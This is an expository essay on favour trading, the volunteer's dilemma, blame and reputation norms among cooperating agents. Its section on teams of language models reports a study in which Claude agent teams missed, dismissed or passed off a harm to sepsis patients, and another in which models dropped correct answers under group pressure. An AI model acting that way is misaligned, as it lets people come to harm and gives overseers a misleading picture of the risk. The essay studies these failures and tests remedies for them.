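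Agents can't reduce the waste just by issuing more chips, because an agent with plenty of them gains less from another. At q = 0.9 and δ = 0.95, if the agents start with three chips each, the sixth chip is worth 1.03 to an agent that already has five, which is barely enough to make helping worthwhile. If they start with four each, the eighth chip is worth only 0.87, so an agent with seven would do better to ignore the request.

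More patient agents can use more chips. Olszewski and Safronov prove that chip strategies can get as close as desired to the best possible payoff if players are patient enough and have enough chips. In the helping game, each agent can start with at most three chips at δ = 0.95, seven at δ = 0.99 and 24 at δ = 0.999. With that many, their payoffs average 1.59, 1.70 and 1.77 a round, out of a possible 1.80. The theorem covers two players in symmetric positions, each with only two possible private situations, such as having seen a request or not.

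### Debts that fade

Under the chip scheme, a player gives up one chip for every favour it receives, and chips never expire. Hauser and Hopenhayn (2008), in *Trading Favors*, relax both rules and find considerably higher payoffs. In their best arrangements, the more credit a player has, the less it gives up for each favour. An agent deep in debt might have to promise two future favours for its next one, for example, while an agent with plenty of credit would give up only one. Debts also shrink gradually when no favours take place, which Hauser and Hopenhayn call forgiveness.

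Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell show how letting debts shrink over time can encourage help. They start with a simple arrangement in which an agent that has done a favour does no more until the other returns it. This wastes half of all chances to help. In their improved arrangement, the agent that is owed a favour still gives some help, because the debt to it shrinks after every period in which neither agent helps. If it hid a chance to help, it would lose some of what it was owed.

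Suppose q = 0.9, δ = 0.95, and agents in the helping game can give part of the help requested. B has just helped A. A should help in full if B makes the next request, while B should give 45% of full help if A makes it. After one quiet round, these shares become 83% and 62%. After two, they are 77% and 69%. A still owes B something, but the two are close to treating each other equally again.

Fading debts also help when requests go missing. An agent in debt may be willing to repay but never see a request that would let it do so. Under ordinary chips it would get no help until it saw such a request, but if debts fade, it gets more help the longer it waits.

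### When punishing silence does better

Crediting help has a downside even if every request gets through, because agents sometimes turn down requests to keep their exchanges balanced, whereas punishment has one only when a request goes unanswered. Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell compare fading favours with an arrangement in which a quiet period makes both players worse off in future. Because the punishment falls equally on both players, neither has to decide who was at fault.

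They find that, for patient players, symmetric punishment does better when quiet periods are rare. The threat of punishment gives each player a strong reason to admit that it can help, but the players seldom have to carry out the threat. If quiet periods are common, honest players are punished too often for it to be worthwhile. For the helping game, their formula gives the same payoff as the smallest sufficient punishment calculated earlier.

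The next table compares average payoffs per round at δ = 0.95. The chip scheme uses as many chips as the agents' patience allows.

| Chance of seeing a request (q) | Best possible | Punishing silence | Chips | Fading favours | One favour at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 1.97 | 1.75 | 1.46 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 1.80 | 1.70 | 1.59 | 1.31 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 1.40 | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
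| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

With these payoffs, punishing silence works better when most requests get through, and chips work better once about 30% are lost. The advantage of chips grows as more requests are lost. Exchanging one favour at a time still works when only 3% of requests get through, whereas punishment needs about 35%. Chips also do better relative to punishment when agents are more patient. At q = 0.9, they match punishment at δ = 0.99 and beat it at δ = 0.999, because patient agents can use more chips but can't reduce what they lose to punishment.

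Chips do better than fading favours in every row. Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell found that fading favours beat the best chip scheme, but their finding applies to moderately patient players who can't use more than a single chip. Their fading arrangement also keeps the two players' total offer of help constant over time, which prevents it from reaching the best possible payoff however patient the players are. Hauser and Hopenhayn don't impose this restriction.

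Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell's third arrangement combines credit and punishment. It begins with a honeymoon, a first period in which both players offer a high level of help because neither owes the other anything. If one helps, they then exchange fading favours, with the helper as the first creditor. If neither helps, both may suffer a punishment, which can mean ending the relationship. In the helping game, a honeymoon improves on fading favours alone whenever q is above one third, but at q = 0.9 and δ = 0.95 it raises the average payoff only from 1.31 to 1.33. The gain is small because the honeymoon lasts one round and agents this patient care mostly about later rounds.

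### How people trade favours

In *Favor Exchange with Private Costs*, Degan, Li and Xie (2024) tested whether people keep count of favours. They had 194 participants play a repeated game in pairs, with an 85% chance of another round after each one. In each round, both players chose whether to do a favour worth 10 to the other. A favour cost the giver either a low amount (1) or a high amount (11 in some sessions, 15 in others). Each player had a 45% chance of a low cost, and the two never had low costs in the same round. Players saw each other's choices but not costs, so a player with a low cost could refuse and let their partner assume that the cost was high.

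Players did favours 54% of the time when the cost was low and 11% when it was high. On a scale from 0 (doing favours only when they are expensive) to 100 (doing them only when they are cheap), pairs averaged 63. They cooperated considerably but still earned well below what the best equilibrium strategies in the study would have given them.

Degan and colleagues then estimated which strategies people had used in the last five games of each session. Never doing a favour was the most common strategy in three of the four versions of the experiment, accounting for 44% to 52% of behaviour. Doing every cheap favour without keeping count accounted for 15% to 42%, depending on the version. This strategy would produce the best joint result if both players followed it, but a selfish partner could exploit it by always claiming a high cost. Strategies equivalent to the chip scheme, with one or two chips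 each, accounted for 12% to 39%.

In half of the sessions, the screen prominently showed each player's balance of favours. In the other half, players could work it out from the history on their screens. Displaying the balance increased the share of chip-like behaviour from 12% to 25% when the high cost was 15, and from 29% to 39% when it was 11. It significantly improved efficiency only when the high cost was 11, and had no clear effect on how often individuals did favours. Displaying the balance probably makes it easier for people to keep count, though not everyone will want to.

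Degan and colleagues considered a strategy in which a player who has received too many favours must restore the balance by doing one, even when the cost is high. When the high cost was 11, this strategy was an equilibrium and would have earned more than ordinary chips, but they found no significant use of it. They also found no significant use of tit-for-tat or the lenient strategies common in noisy prisoner's dilemmas. This makes sense in a game where refusing is often the efficient choice.

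The experiment is a better guide to colleagues that may be too busy to help than to those that miss requests, because its participants always knew they had a decision to make and how much they would give up by doing a favour.

### Unequal needs

A ledger with equal prices works badly if one agent needs more help than the other. Suppose A makes four requests for every one that B makes. Once A has spent its starting chips, it can't receive more favours than it gives, so it will get help with only about a quarter of its requests. Olszewski and Safronov find that asymmetric games need more flexible prices, which they create by letting a favour earn chips with some probability. The agents could also set different prices, so that A earns four chips for each favour it does and B earns one.

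But changing the prices doesn't give B much reason to take part. *Management Rotation as a Mechanism to Support Favor Exchanges in Organizations* (Argyres and Zanarone, 2026) models company divisions with unequal needs, where managers can see whether a favour was possible. With the payoffs of the helping game and every request visible, full cooperation would earn B an average of 0.2 a round and A 3.8. Helping would be worthwhile for B only if it valued the future at δ = 0.83 or more. The paper proposes moving managers between divisions, so that today's usual giver expects to become the usual receiver. If the agents in the example swapped jobs often enough for each to expect about 2 a round, they would need a δ of only about 0.33. Rotation is unnecessary if the agents are already patient enough to cooperate in fixed roles.

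Unequal channels cause a similar problem. If A and B need help equally often, but A sees 90% of B's requests and B sees only 50% of A's, B will earn fewer chips than it needs. B will eventually get help with only about half of its requests, even though it is willing to help and the scheme doesn't accuse it of anything.

The chip scheme also charges the same for every request, however urgent. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) criticises classical favour trading on similar grounds, because it tracks favours owed but not how urgently someone needs one. Under the chip scheme, help with a leak of customer data costs one chip, as does help with a routine test, so an agent that has just spent its last chip on the test can't get help with the leak. In karma schemes, participants bid for resources with an artificial currency, so they can save up for urgent needs.

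### Newcomers and unwanted help

A new agent has no record of helping anyone. If it starts without chips, it can't get help until someone else needs help and it can earn a chip by providing it. If it starts with three, it can use them to get help worth 15, then leave without helping anyone. An agent that can return under a new name could do this repeatedly.

Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell contrast their honeymoon with work by Watson, in which partners who don't know each other's intentions may start small and raise the stakes as they learn about each other. In Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell's own model, each player already knows what the other wants, so they can safely start big. An asker that knows little about a newcomer is closer to Watson's case, so it might give the newcomer one chip at first and raise the limit after the newcomer has returned some favours.

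In a larger team, agents could accept one another's chips, so a newcomer could earn credit by helping anyone. *Designing Practical Distributed Exchange for Online Communities* (2011) notes that tokens can work without the central record-keeper that a shared ledger would need. It contrasts tokens with a theory of cooperation among strangers in which an agent that sees a refusal stops helping anyone, so one failure to help can spread until nobody helps.

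Finally, agents that earn credit for helping have a reason to help when nobody needs it. An agent short of chips might run tests that nobody asked for and demand payment. Argyres and Zanarone mention related research on people who give unrequested and often not very useful gifts to signal that they are willing to reciprocate. Even useful favours may not create the sense of obligation the giver hopes for. *How "Organization" Can Weaken the Norm of Reciprocity* (Belmi and Pfeffer, 2015) reports five experiments testing whether people feel less obliged to return favours in organisational settings.

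The simplest remedy is to award chips only for requested help. The agents could also require the help to be useful, but often only the recipient knows whether it was, and a recipient that wants to keep its chip can say it wasn't. In Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell's model, too, an investment can fail and only the recipient sees the result. Their fading arrangement can give the sender the same credit whether or not the investment succeeds. Under that rule, a helper that ran the requested tests would earn its chip even if they found nothing, as long as the asker could verify that it had run them.

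## When several agents could have helped

An agent may post a request for help where several colleagues can read it. If nobody replies, a colleague may have seen the request and been willing to help, but left the job to someone else.

People are also less likely to help when others could help instead, which psychologists call the bystander effect. The psychologist Steven Pinker describes the classic experiments, by John Darley and Bibb Latané, in a 2025 book excerpt in Behavioral Scientist. Of the people who faced a staged emergency alone, 30% did nothing, compared with 80% of those who sat beside an actor who ignored it. Darley and Latané suspected a diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone assumes that someone else will step in.

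### The volunteer's dilemma

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann explained the effect with a game called the volunteer's dilemma. Every member of a group benefits if at least one of them acts, but whoever acts gives something up. Each member would prefer that someone else act, but would rather act than have nobody do so.

Suppose n agents all depend on the same release, and any of them could run the database tests. If at least one does, every agent gains b = 5, and each agent that runs them loses c = 1. In the helping game, by contrast, only the asker benefits. The agents decide at the same time, without talking first. Each sees the request with probability q, independently of the others, and helps with probability p if it sees it.

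An agent that has seen the request gets b − c by helping. If it leaves the job to the others, it gets b unless all n − 1 of them are silent, which has probability (1 − qp)^(n−1). If agents all behave alike and sometimes help and sometimes don't, the two choices must be equally good:

b − c = b[1 − (1 − qp)^(n−1)]

This simplifies to

(1 − qp)^(n−1) = c/b

In *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, Campos-Mercade (2020) solves the case where everyone sees the request: each agent helps with probability 1 − (c/b)^(1/(n − 1)).

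With five agents and c/b = 0.2, qp is about 0.33. At q = 0.9, an agent that sees the request therefore helps 37% of the time, and at q = 0.5 it helps 66% of the time. If q is below 0.33, every agent that sees the request helps, because even then too few others are likely to act.

The chance that nobody helps, (1 − qp)^5, is about 13% whether q is 0.5 or 0.9. Improving the channel from 0.5 to 0.9 doesn't make help more likely, because agents rely more on their colleagues when they expect more of them to have seen the request.

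Asking more agents can even make help less likely. The table shows what happens at q = 0.9.

| Agents who could help | Chance of helping once seen (p) | Chance that nobody helps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10% |
| 2 | 89% | 4% |
| 3 | 61% | 9% |
| 5 | 37% | 13% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% |

A second agent is useful because it may see a request that the first one missed. But with four or more, agents leave so much to each other that the asker would do better to ask just one.

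Agents also do worse when they don't know how many others can act. *Bystanders* (Glazer, Hassin and Nowik, 2025) finds that this uncertainty makes each person more likely to act than in a group of known size, but makes it less likely that anyone acts. Missed requests create this uncertainty. If nine agents each have a 50% chance of seeing a request, an agent that sees it expects four others on average to have seen it, the same number as in a group of five where everyone sees every request. Each agent that sees the request helps 36% of the time, compared with 33% in the group of five, but the chance that nobody helps is 16% rather than 13%.

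### Groups that include unwilling helpers

Campos-Mercade tested the volunteer's dilemma in a laboratory. One participant, the victim, lost money over time until a bystander paid a fixed amount to stop the loss. When there was only one bystander, most helped immediately. With two, most waited several seconds, and with four they waited longer. The waiting suggests that bystanders hoped someone else would pay. If they had only felt less responsible in a larger group, fewer might have helped, but those who did would have had no reason to delay.

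Contrary to the model, victims were more likely to get help in larger groups, and they got it sooner. Campos-Mercade attributes this to the roughly 30% of participants who never helped. If 30% of bystanders never help, a victim with one bystander has a 30% chance of getting no help, but the chance that all four bystanders in a group are unwilling is less than 1%. *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?* (Fromell, Nosenzo and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar pattern in an experiment on giving. People gave less often when others could also give, yet the recipient ended up better off.

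An asker that doubts that its colleagues are willing to help therefore has a good reason to ask several of them. If it is confident that they are all willing, it should probably ask only one or two.

### Blaming one silent agent among several

The asker can estimate whether a silent agent saw its request by using the formula for a single colleague with p in place of h. The results for five agents depend heavily on the channel.

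| Chance of seeing a request (q) | Chance of helping once seen (p) | Chance that a given silent agent saw it | Chance that at least one agent saw it, if nobody helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 37% | 85% | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 25% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At q = 0.9, a silent agent very probably saw the request and left it to someone else. At q = 0.3, a silent agent certainly missed the request, because everyone who sees a request on a channel this poor helps. At q = 0.5, each silent agent probably missed the request, but at least one of the five probably saw it. The asker can then reasonably believe that one of them let it down, without having good grounds to blame any particular agent.

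Even an agent that saw the request and refused deserves less blame if others were asked too. It believed there was a 20% chance that nobody else would help, so its degree of blame under Chockler and Halpern's definition is 0.2, compared with 1 for a sole colleague that refuses. The 0.2 equals c/b, whatever the size of the group. At q = 0.9, the asker estimates a given silent agent's degree of blame at about 0.85 × 0.2, or 0.17.

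As with Friedenberg and Halpern's fishermen, this may seem to assign everyone too little blame. The five agents could have avoided the problem by agreeing beforehand who would run the tests, and the group deserves much of the blame for not doing so.

People can easily overestimate how many bystanders refused to help. In 1964, the *New York Times* reported that dozens of people had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in Queens without calling the police. Pinker explains that the newspaper later admitted that only six people had witnessed any part of it. Some of them thought they were hearing a quarrel, and two people did call the police.

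### What potential helpers know about each other

In the volunteer's dilemma, an agent's choice depends on what it thinks the others will do, which depends on what they know. Suppose B and C could both run the tests and each cares only about its own payoff. The table shows what B should do as it learns more about C, assuming that C knows one level less than B.

| What B knows | What B expects C to do | B's best choice |
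|---|---|---|
| Somebody needs to run the tests | Nothing, since C may not know | Help |
| C knows about the tests too | Help, since C thinks it is the only one who knows | Leave it to C |
| C knows that B knows | Leave it to B | Help |
| C knows that B knows that C knows | Help | Leave it to C |

If the request is common knowledge, neither agent knows more than the other, so they face the ordinary volunteer's dilemma and should each help only some of the time.

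Thomas, De Freitas and colleagues (2016), in *Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect*, tested whether people reason like this. In three experiments, participants in groups of two or five decided whether to help a fictional person who needed at least one volunteer. As Pinker, who worked on the study, describes it, participants imagined that they were merchants in a market whose owner sometimes needed help. A merchant who volunteered gave up half of the day's earnings, but if nobody volunteered, the owner fined every merchant all of their earnings. A loudspeaker or a messenger told the merchants when the owner needed help, and the messenger might also tell them what the other merchants knew.

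People's choices followed the alternating pattern in the table. They tended to help when they had private knowledge, hold back when they knew that others knew, help again at the next level and hold back at the one after that. When the loudspeaker made the need common knowledge, they helped at a rate in between, and they helped less in larger groups, as the theory predicts. With these payoffs, selfish merchants should volunteer 50% of the time in a group of two and 16% in a group of five. Group size made little or no difference when people had private knowledge or knew only a few levels of what the others knew. Thomas and colleagues conclude that the bystander effect may come from strategic reasoning rather than a weaker feeling of responsibility.

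Their results give an asker a reason to be careful about copying others into a message. Suppose the asker sends B a request to run the tests and copies in C without telling B. C will expect B to run them, but C knows only that the request was sent, not that B saw it. If the probability q that B sees it is 0.9, C gets 4.5 on average by leaving the job to B and 4 by doing it, so C will not help. In one case in ten, B will have missed the request and nobody will help, even though C knew that somebody was needed. C would do better to help only if q were below 0.8.

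Common knowledge has a different effect when the helper shares it with the person who needs help. In *Common knowledge that help is needed increases helping behavior in children*, Siposova, Grueneisen and colleagues had 100 six-year-olds choose between collecting stickers and helping an injured adult who couldn't move a box off a chair. Children who helped had to give up the rest of the stickers. They all wore headphones that played no sound, so they could hear the adult talk about the problem. Half knew that the adult knew they could hear her, while the others believed she thought they couldn't.

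When the adult's need was common knowledge, 48% of the children helped, after an average of 26 seconds. When the children could pretend not to have heard, 28% helped, after an average of 34 seconds. Taking speed into account as well, Siposova and colleagues estimate that common knowledge roughly doubled the rate of helping, though the uncertainty is large (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 4.09 times). They can't tell whether common knowledge encouraged children to help or private knowledge encouraged them to be selfish.

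The children who believed the adult thought they couldn't hear had an excuse not to help, like an agent that can pass off a refusal as a missed request. The experiment suggests that some helpers use this excuse. But it involved only one potential helper, so nobody could hope that someone else would act. To get the benefit of common knowledge without the bystander effect, an asker could make sure that one particular colleague knows about the request and knows that the asker is aware of this.

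A request on a shared board may seem to do the same for a whole team. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, studied when people think others have common knowledge. In the first study, 60 people read about two characters who both knew of an event, such as a car crash. In some versions, the characters saw it together. In others, one or both learned privately that the other knew. Participants then rated how certain they were that one character held various beliefs about the other's beliefs.

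When the characters had seen the event together, participants' average certainty that a character knew about it was 87.7 out of 100. It was 72.5 for a belief with six levels of "she knows that I know". Most participants (63.3%) also thought a character in this situation would be justified in holding a belief with 18 levels, which is far too complicated to follow. In the second study, 57 people watched animations of two security guards who saw someone spill coffee. When the guards could see each other watching, 89.5% of participants endorsed the 18-level belief.

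Some participants also inferred common knowledge where there was none. In the second study, 17.5% endorsed the 18-level belief even when neither guard knew that the other had seen the spill. Two of the three researchers made a similar mistake when designing the study, and the third caught it.

An asker can make the same mistake with a shared board. At q = 0.9, the chance that all five agents see a post is only 59%, and an agent that sees it can't tell which others have. An asker that treats the post as common knowledge will blame agents that never saw it, and agents that treat it that way will rely on colleagues that don't know about the request.

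### When responsibility is shared, or nobody has it

In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) count an agent as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. They call responsibility diffused if two or more agents are responsible for the same outcome, regardless of how responsible those agents feel.

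Their main example is a bill that the US Congress passes and the president vetoes, after which Congress fails to override the veto. The president could have signed the bill and Congress could have overridden the veto, so both are responsible for its failure. Likewise, if any of five agents could have run the tests and none did, all five are responsible.

Naumov and Tao prove that a decision process can avoid diffusion of responsibility completely only if it always reaches a point where one agent has the power to choose any outcome alone. They call such a process an elected dictatorship. With only two agents, one of them must have this power from the start. But giving one agent full power is not enough to prevent diffusion. In their model, Congress can pass or kill any bill by itself, yet the president still shares responsibility for the failed bill.

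The opposite problem is a responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible for a bad outcome. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) discusses a prisoner who will be executed unless a clemency board and a governor both support clemency. If the board refuses first, the governor can't save the prisoner. But the board couldn't have guaranteed the prisoner's survival either, since the governor might have refused, so neither is responsible by this definition. The same gap appears in the earlier example of a release that needed both database tests and a security check. Chockler and Halpern's measure avoids it there by holding each silent colleague half responsible.

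Naumov and Tao's theorem assumes that agents act in turn and see every earlier move, so it doesn't cover missed requests. Like Chockler and Halpern's measure, the definition counts an agent as responsible even if it never saw the request. If the asker instead counts only agents that saw the request, silence alone doesn't show whether there is a gap, diffusion or neither. If q = 0.5 and none of five agents helps, there is a 23% chance of a gap because nobody saw the request, a 37% chance of diffusion because several agents did, and a 39% chance of neither because exactly one did.

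### Diffusion of responsibility in teams of language models

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated whether agents that would prevent a harm when working alone fail to prevent it in a team. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 patient records, and the researchers tested the finished program on another 100. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and every missed case of sepsis was fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to trade for lower costs. Their safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the program caught.

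In another task, agents built a news recommender that was supposed to attract many views while avoiding misinformation. These goals also conflicted because the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. The safety score was the share of the 50 recommended articles that were not misinformation.

Either one agent did the whole job, or a project manager divided it among eight coders, who couldn't message each other. All the agents in a team ran on the same model. The researchers typically ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Anthropic models. The table shows how much lower the average safety score was for teams than for single agents.

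| Model | Sepsis gap (percentage points) | Recommender gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how a team will behave on another.

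To find out why teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, discovered that the program was missing sepsis patients, and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents tested the program less often than single agents did and discovered the harm less often. When they did discover it, they were less likely to try to fix it. Some agents argued that the harm didn't need fixing, said another agent should fix it, or ignored it.

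Before blaming a team for a harm, an asker would want to know whether the team failed to discover it, which resembles missing a request, or discovered it and did nothing, which resembles refusing one. Neither comparison is exact. A coder that never tested the complete program could have tested it, so it is more like an agent that doesn't check its inbox than one that was never sent a message because the message got lost. A coder that ignored a harm outside its own part of the program may have been following its instructions. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that staying within an assigned task can be sensible, since agents that exceed their instructions can also cause harm.

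Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. The researchers used a regression to see how much of this gap remained after controlling for what the agents did. Controlling for whether anyone tested the program reduced it to 18.4 points. Adding discovery of the problem reduced it to 16.8, and adding attempts to fix the problem reduced it to 3.9. Together, the three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap.

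The last step makes the biggest difference, but that doesn't show that inaction did more damage than ignorance. Agents can't fix a harm they haven't discovered, so this step also reflects some of the effect of discovery. The 84% doesn't prove cause and effect either, because the researchers randomly assigned runs to teams or single agents but didn't control whether agents tested or fixed anything. The model that read the transcripts also had information about how each program had performed, though it had to support every positive judgment with a quotation.

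Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to make teams behave more like single agents. They told every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole program's safety and should fix any problem it saw, but this wasn't enough. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help either. Making one coder the safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and authority to change any file, raised the average sepsis score by 26.4 points, slightly more than the original gap. The gain ranged from 79 points with Mythos Preview to zero with Opus 4.1, which had only a small gap to close. Testing, discovery and fixing accounted for 76% of the average improvement, which fits the idea that teams had lacked an agent that saw the whole program as its job.

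A safety document written by the project manager raised the score by 15.2 points. It barely changed how often agents tested the program or discovered harm, so it probably worked by making their decisions more cautious. Combining the document with a safety lead raised the score by 31.8 points and was the most reliable arrangement.

Diffusion of responsibility explains much less of the recommender results. Single agents scored 12.4 points higher than teams, but testing, discovery and fixing accounted for only 16% of the gap, a share that was not statistically significant. A safety lead alone raised the score by 1.5 points, and a safety lead combined with a document raised it by 8.5. On average, agents discovered harm in 7% of team runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis task. Because their estimates are precise, the researchers think the effect of these behaviours really is small here.

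They also had agents write consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom made unethical requests, such as help evading sanctions. Claude Opus 4.1 teams scored worse on ethics than a single agent, but adding an independent ethics lead raised their scores above the single agent's. The evidence for naming a responsible agent is therefore good but uneven, and all of it comes from Anthropic's models.

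Unlike the volunteer's dilemma, these experiments gave coders no personal reason to leave a problem to others. The teams shared a goal and still behaved somewhat like bystanders, probably because each coder had a narrow task. An asker that gets no help from such a team should look at how the team divided its work before concluding that its members are selfish.

### A different kind of bystander effect

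*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) uses "bystander effect" to mean something else. In 22,500 runs, Shehata and Li gave language models problems to solve, along with a description of up to five other models that supported a wrong answer. The other models were simulated, so no messages passed between agents.

When two simulated models backed the wrong answer, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% to 43% on one set of problems, from 100% to 23% on another and from 98% to 9% on a third. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no such effect. Sometimes a model worked out the right answer in its reasoning and then gave the wrong one.

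This is good evidence that some models give in to a group, but it shows little about whether they ignore requests when others could help, because every additional bystander also supported the wrong answer. Shehata and Li acknowledge that their measure mixes diffusion of responsibility with pressure to conform. Researchers could separate the two by telling models that others were available to solve the problem without saying what those others thought. In some of the failures, models did disengage from the task instead of adopting the wrong answer, which is closer to what a bystander does.

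### Naming one agent to respond

In the volunteer's dilemma, too, the agents can do better by choosing a responder in advance. With five agents and q = 0.9, suppose everyone knows that B will run the tests whenever it sees a request. Another agent that sees the request gets 4.5 on average by leaving the job to B and 4 by helping, so it doesn't help. B knows that nobody else will act, so it helps. The chance that nobody helps falls from 13% to 10%, and the agents never duplicate work. B does worse than the others, with an average payoff of 3.6, but the agents can take turns being the responder.

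This arrangement holds only while q is at least 0.8. On a worse channel, B misses so many requests that the others would do better to help too.

Naming B also makes blame easier to assign. If B sees the request and refuses, it knows that nobody else will help, so its degree of blame is 1 instead of 0.2. The other four can cite the agreement, although each one that saw the request knew there was a 10% chance that B had missed it. The asker can concentrate on finding out whether B saw the request.

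A deputy could cover for B's missed requests. If C runs the tests whenever B hasn't responded by a deadline, a request would go unanswered only if both missed it, which has a probability of 1%. But a selfish B would then have a reason to wait for C, because it would get 4.5 on average by leaving the job to C and 4 by doing it. The deputy would therefore bring back the problem that naming B was meant to solve. To prevent this, the group could penalize B by at least 0.5 whenever C has to step in or nobody helps. B would also be penalized for the one request in ten that it missed, losing an average of at least 0.05 per request.

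## Blame by observers who saw different things

In a large team, an agent may rarely deal with the same colleague twice, so it has to judge colleagues by how they have treated others. Game theorists call this indirect reciprocity, in which agents help others to earn a good reputation and third parties later help them because of it. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) divides the problem into deciding how to act given a partner's reputation and deciding how to assess what others have done. Missed requests make assessment especially hard, because a bystander usually knows even less than the asker about why a colleague stayed silent.

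### Norms for judging help and refusal

In the standard model, agents meet in random pairs. One, the recipient, needs help, and the other, the donor, decides whether to give it. Observers then label the donor good or bad. A social norm combines a rule for assigning these labels with a rule for acting on them, which is usually to help good agents and refuse bad ones. The table compares three ways of labelling the donor.

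| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple Standing | Stern Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good agent | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good agent | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad agent | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses a bad agent | Bad | Good | Good |

Under image scoring, an agent that refuses to help a bad colleague damages its own reputation, so it has little reason to refuse. Simple Standing and Stern Judging, which belong to a group of norms called the leading eight, fix this by taking the recipient's reputation into account. According to *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, the leading eight share four principles: good agents keep their reputation by helping each other, an agent that refuses a good colleague becomes bad, a good agent may refuse a bad one without penalty, and a bad agent can recover by helping a good one. If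 errors are rare and all agents have the same opinion of each colleague, no agent gains by departing from any of the eight.

### One silence, two verdicts

Agents may have different opinions if they saw different things. Suppose everyone starts with a good reputation, and B misses a request from A. C sees the request and B's silence, and concludes that B refused. D doesn't see the request, so as far as it knows, nothing happened. Both C and D see everything after that.

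| Event | C's verdict | D's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| B doesn't answer A's request | B is bad | None |
| B asks C for help, and C refuses | C is good, because B is bad | C is bad, because B is good |
| B asks D for help, and D helps | D is good under Simple Standing but bad under Stern Judging | D is good |
| C asks D for help, and D refuses | D is bad, because C is good | D is good, because C is bad |

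C and D have both followed the norm, and neither has missed a request, but each now considers the other bad. Under Stern Judging, the conflict starts one step sooner, because C judges D bad for helping B. Other observers will side with C or D depending on what they think of B. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains that disagreements can multiply because agents that disagree about a colleague also judge its later interactions differently.

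### How far disagreement spreads

To see how bad this can get, suppose each agent bases its opinions on different events, so that one agent's opinion of a colleague says nothing about another's. Let h be the share of agents that a typical observer considers good. If no requests go missing, a donor gets a good label under Stern Judging only when it and the observer agree about the recipient, so

h = h² + (1 − h)²

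The solutions are 1 and 1/2, but only 1/2 is stable. If observers wrongly consider 1% of agents bad, a donor and an observer will disagree about nearly 2% of recipients. The share of agents labeled bad then doubles to 2% and keeps growing until it reaches half.

The next table gives the results when q = 0.9 and observers treat every silence they see as a refusal.

| Norm and opinions | Agents considered good | Requests answered |
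|---|---|---|
| Either norm, shared opinions | 91% | 82% |
| Simple Standing, independent opinions | 76% | 68% |
| Stern Judging, independent opinions | 50% | 45% |

When observers form opinions independently, an agent's reputation under Stern Judging is equally likely to be good or bad, whatever the agent does. An agent that always refused would earn 2.25 a round in the helping game, while one that followed the norm would earn 1.80. Simple Standing deters refusal, but it gives agents too little reason to refuse bad colleagues. An agent that helped everyone would earn 3.26 a round, compared with 2.74 for one that followed the norm, because some observers would always disapprove of a refusal. If agents therefore stop refusing anyone, constant refusers can exploit them.

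*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) tested the leading eight norms when agents form their own opinions. Most were no longer stable once observers sometimes misperceived what a donor did. Even when one of the norms evolved, cooperation could fall considerably if errors were common. In *Communication is key for cooperation in society, study finds*, the researcher Josef Tkadlec says that under some of the norms, a single disagreement could split a population into two hostile groups.

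Le and Baek (2025), in *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness*, studied agents that each mislabeled others at their own fixed rate, from 0% to 50%. By their formula, an agent that never mislabeled others would consider about 75% of them good under Simple Standing, but only 50% under Stern Judging. Judging carefully helps little under Stern Judging when other agents act on different opinions. *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* simulated deliberate deception and found that cooperation disappeared in every run under Stern Judging but survived in some runs under Simple Standing.

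### Gossip, scores and leniency

Agents can reduce disagreement by sharing their opinions. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) analyses a model in which agents gossip for a time τ between observations. If one agent considers a colleague good, gossip multiplies the chance that another considers that colleague bad by e^(−τ). When half of all agents have a bad reputation, this chance is 50% without gossip, 18% when τ = 1 and 2.5% when τ = 3.

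Stern Judging becomes stable if gossip lasts long enough and b/c is more than 1/(1 − 2μ), where μ is the chance that an observer assigns the wrong label. If μ is 5%, b/c has to be above 1.11. In the helping game, b/c is 5, so the main obstacle is getting agents to gossip for long enough.

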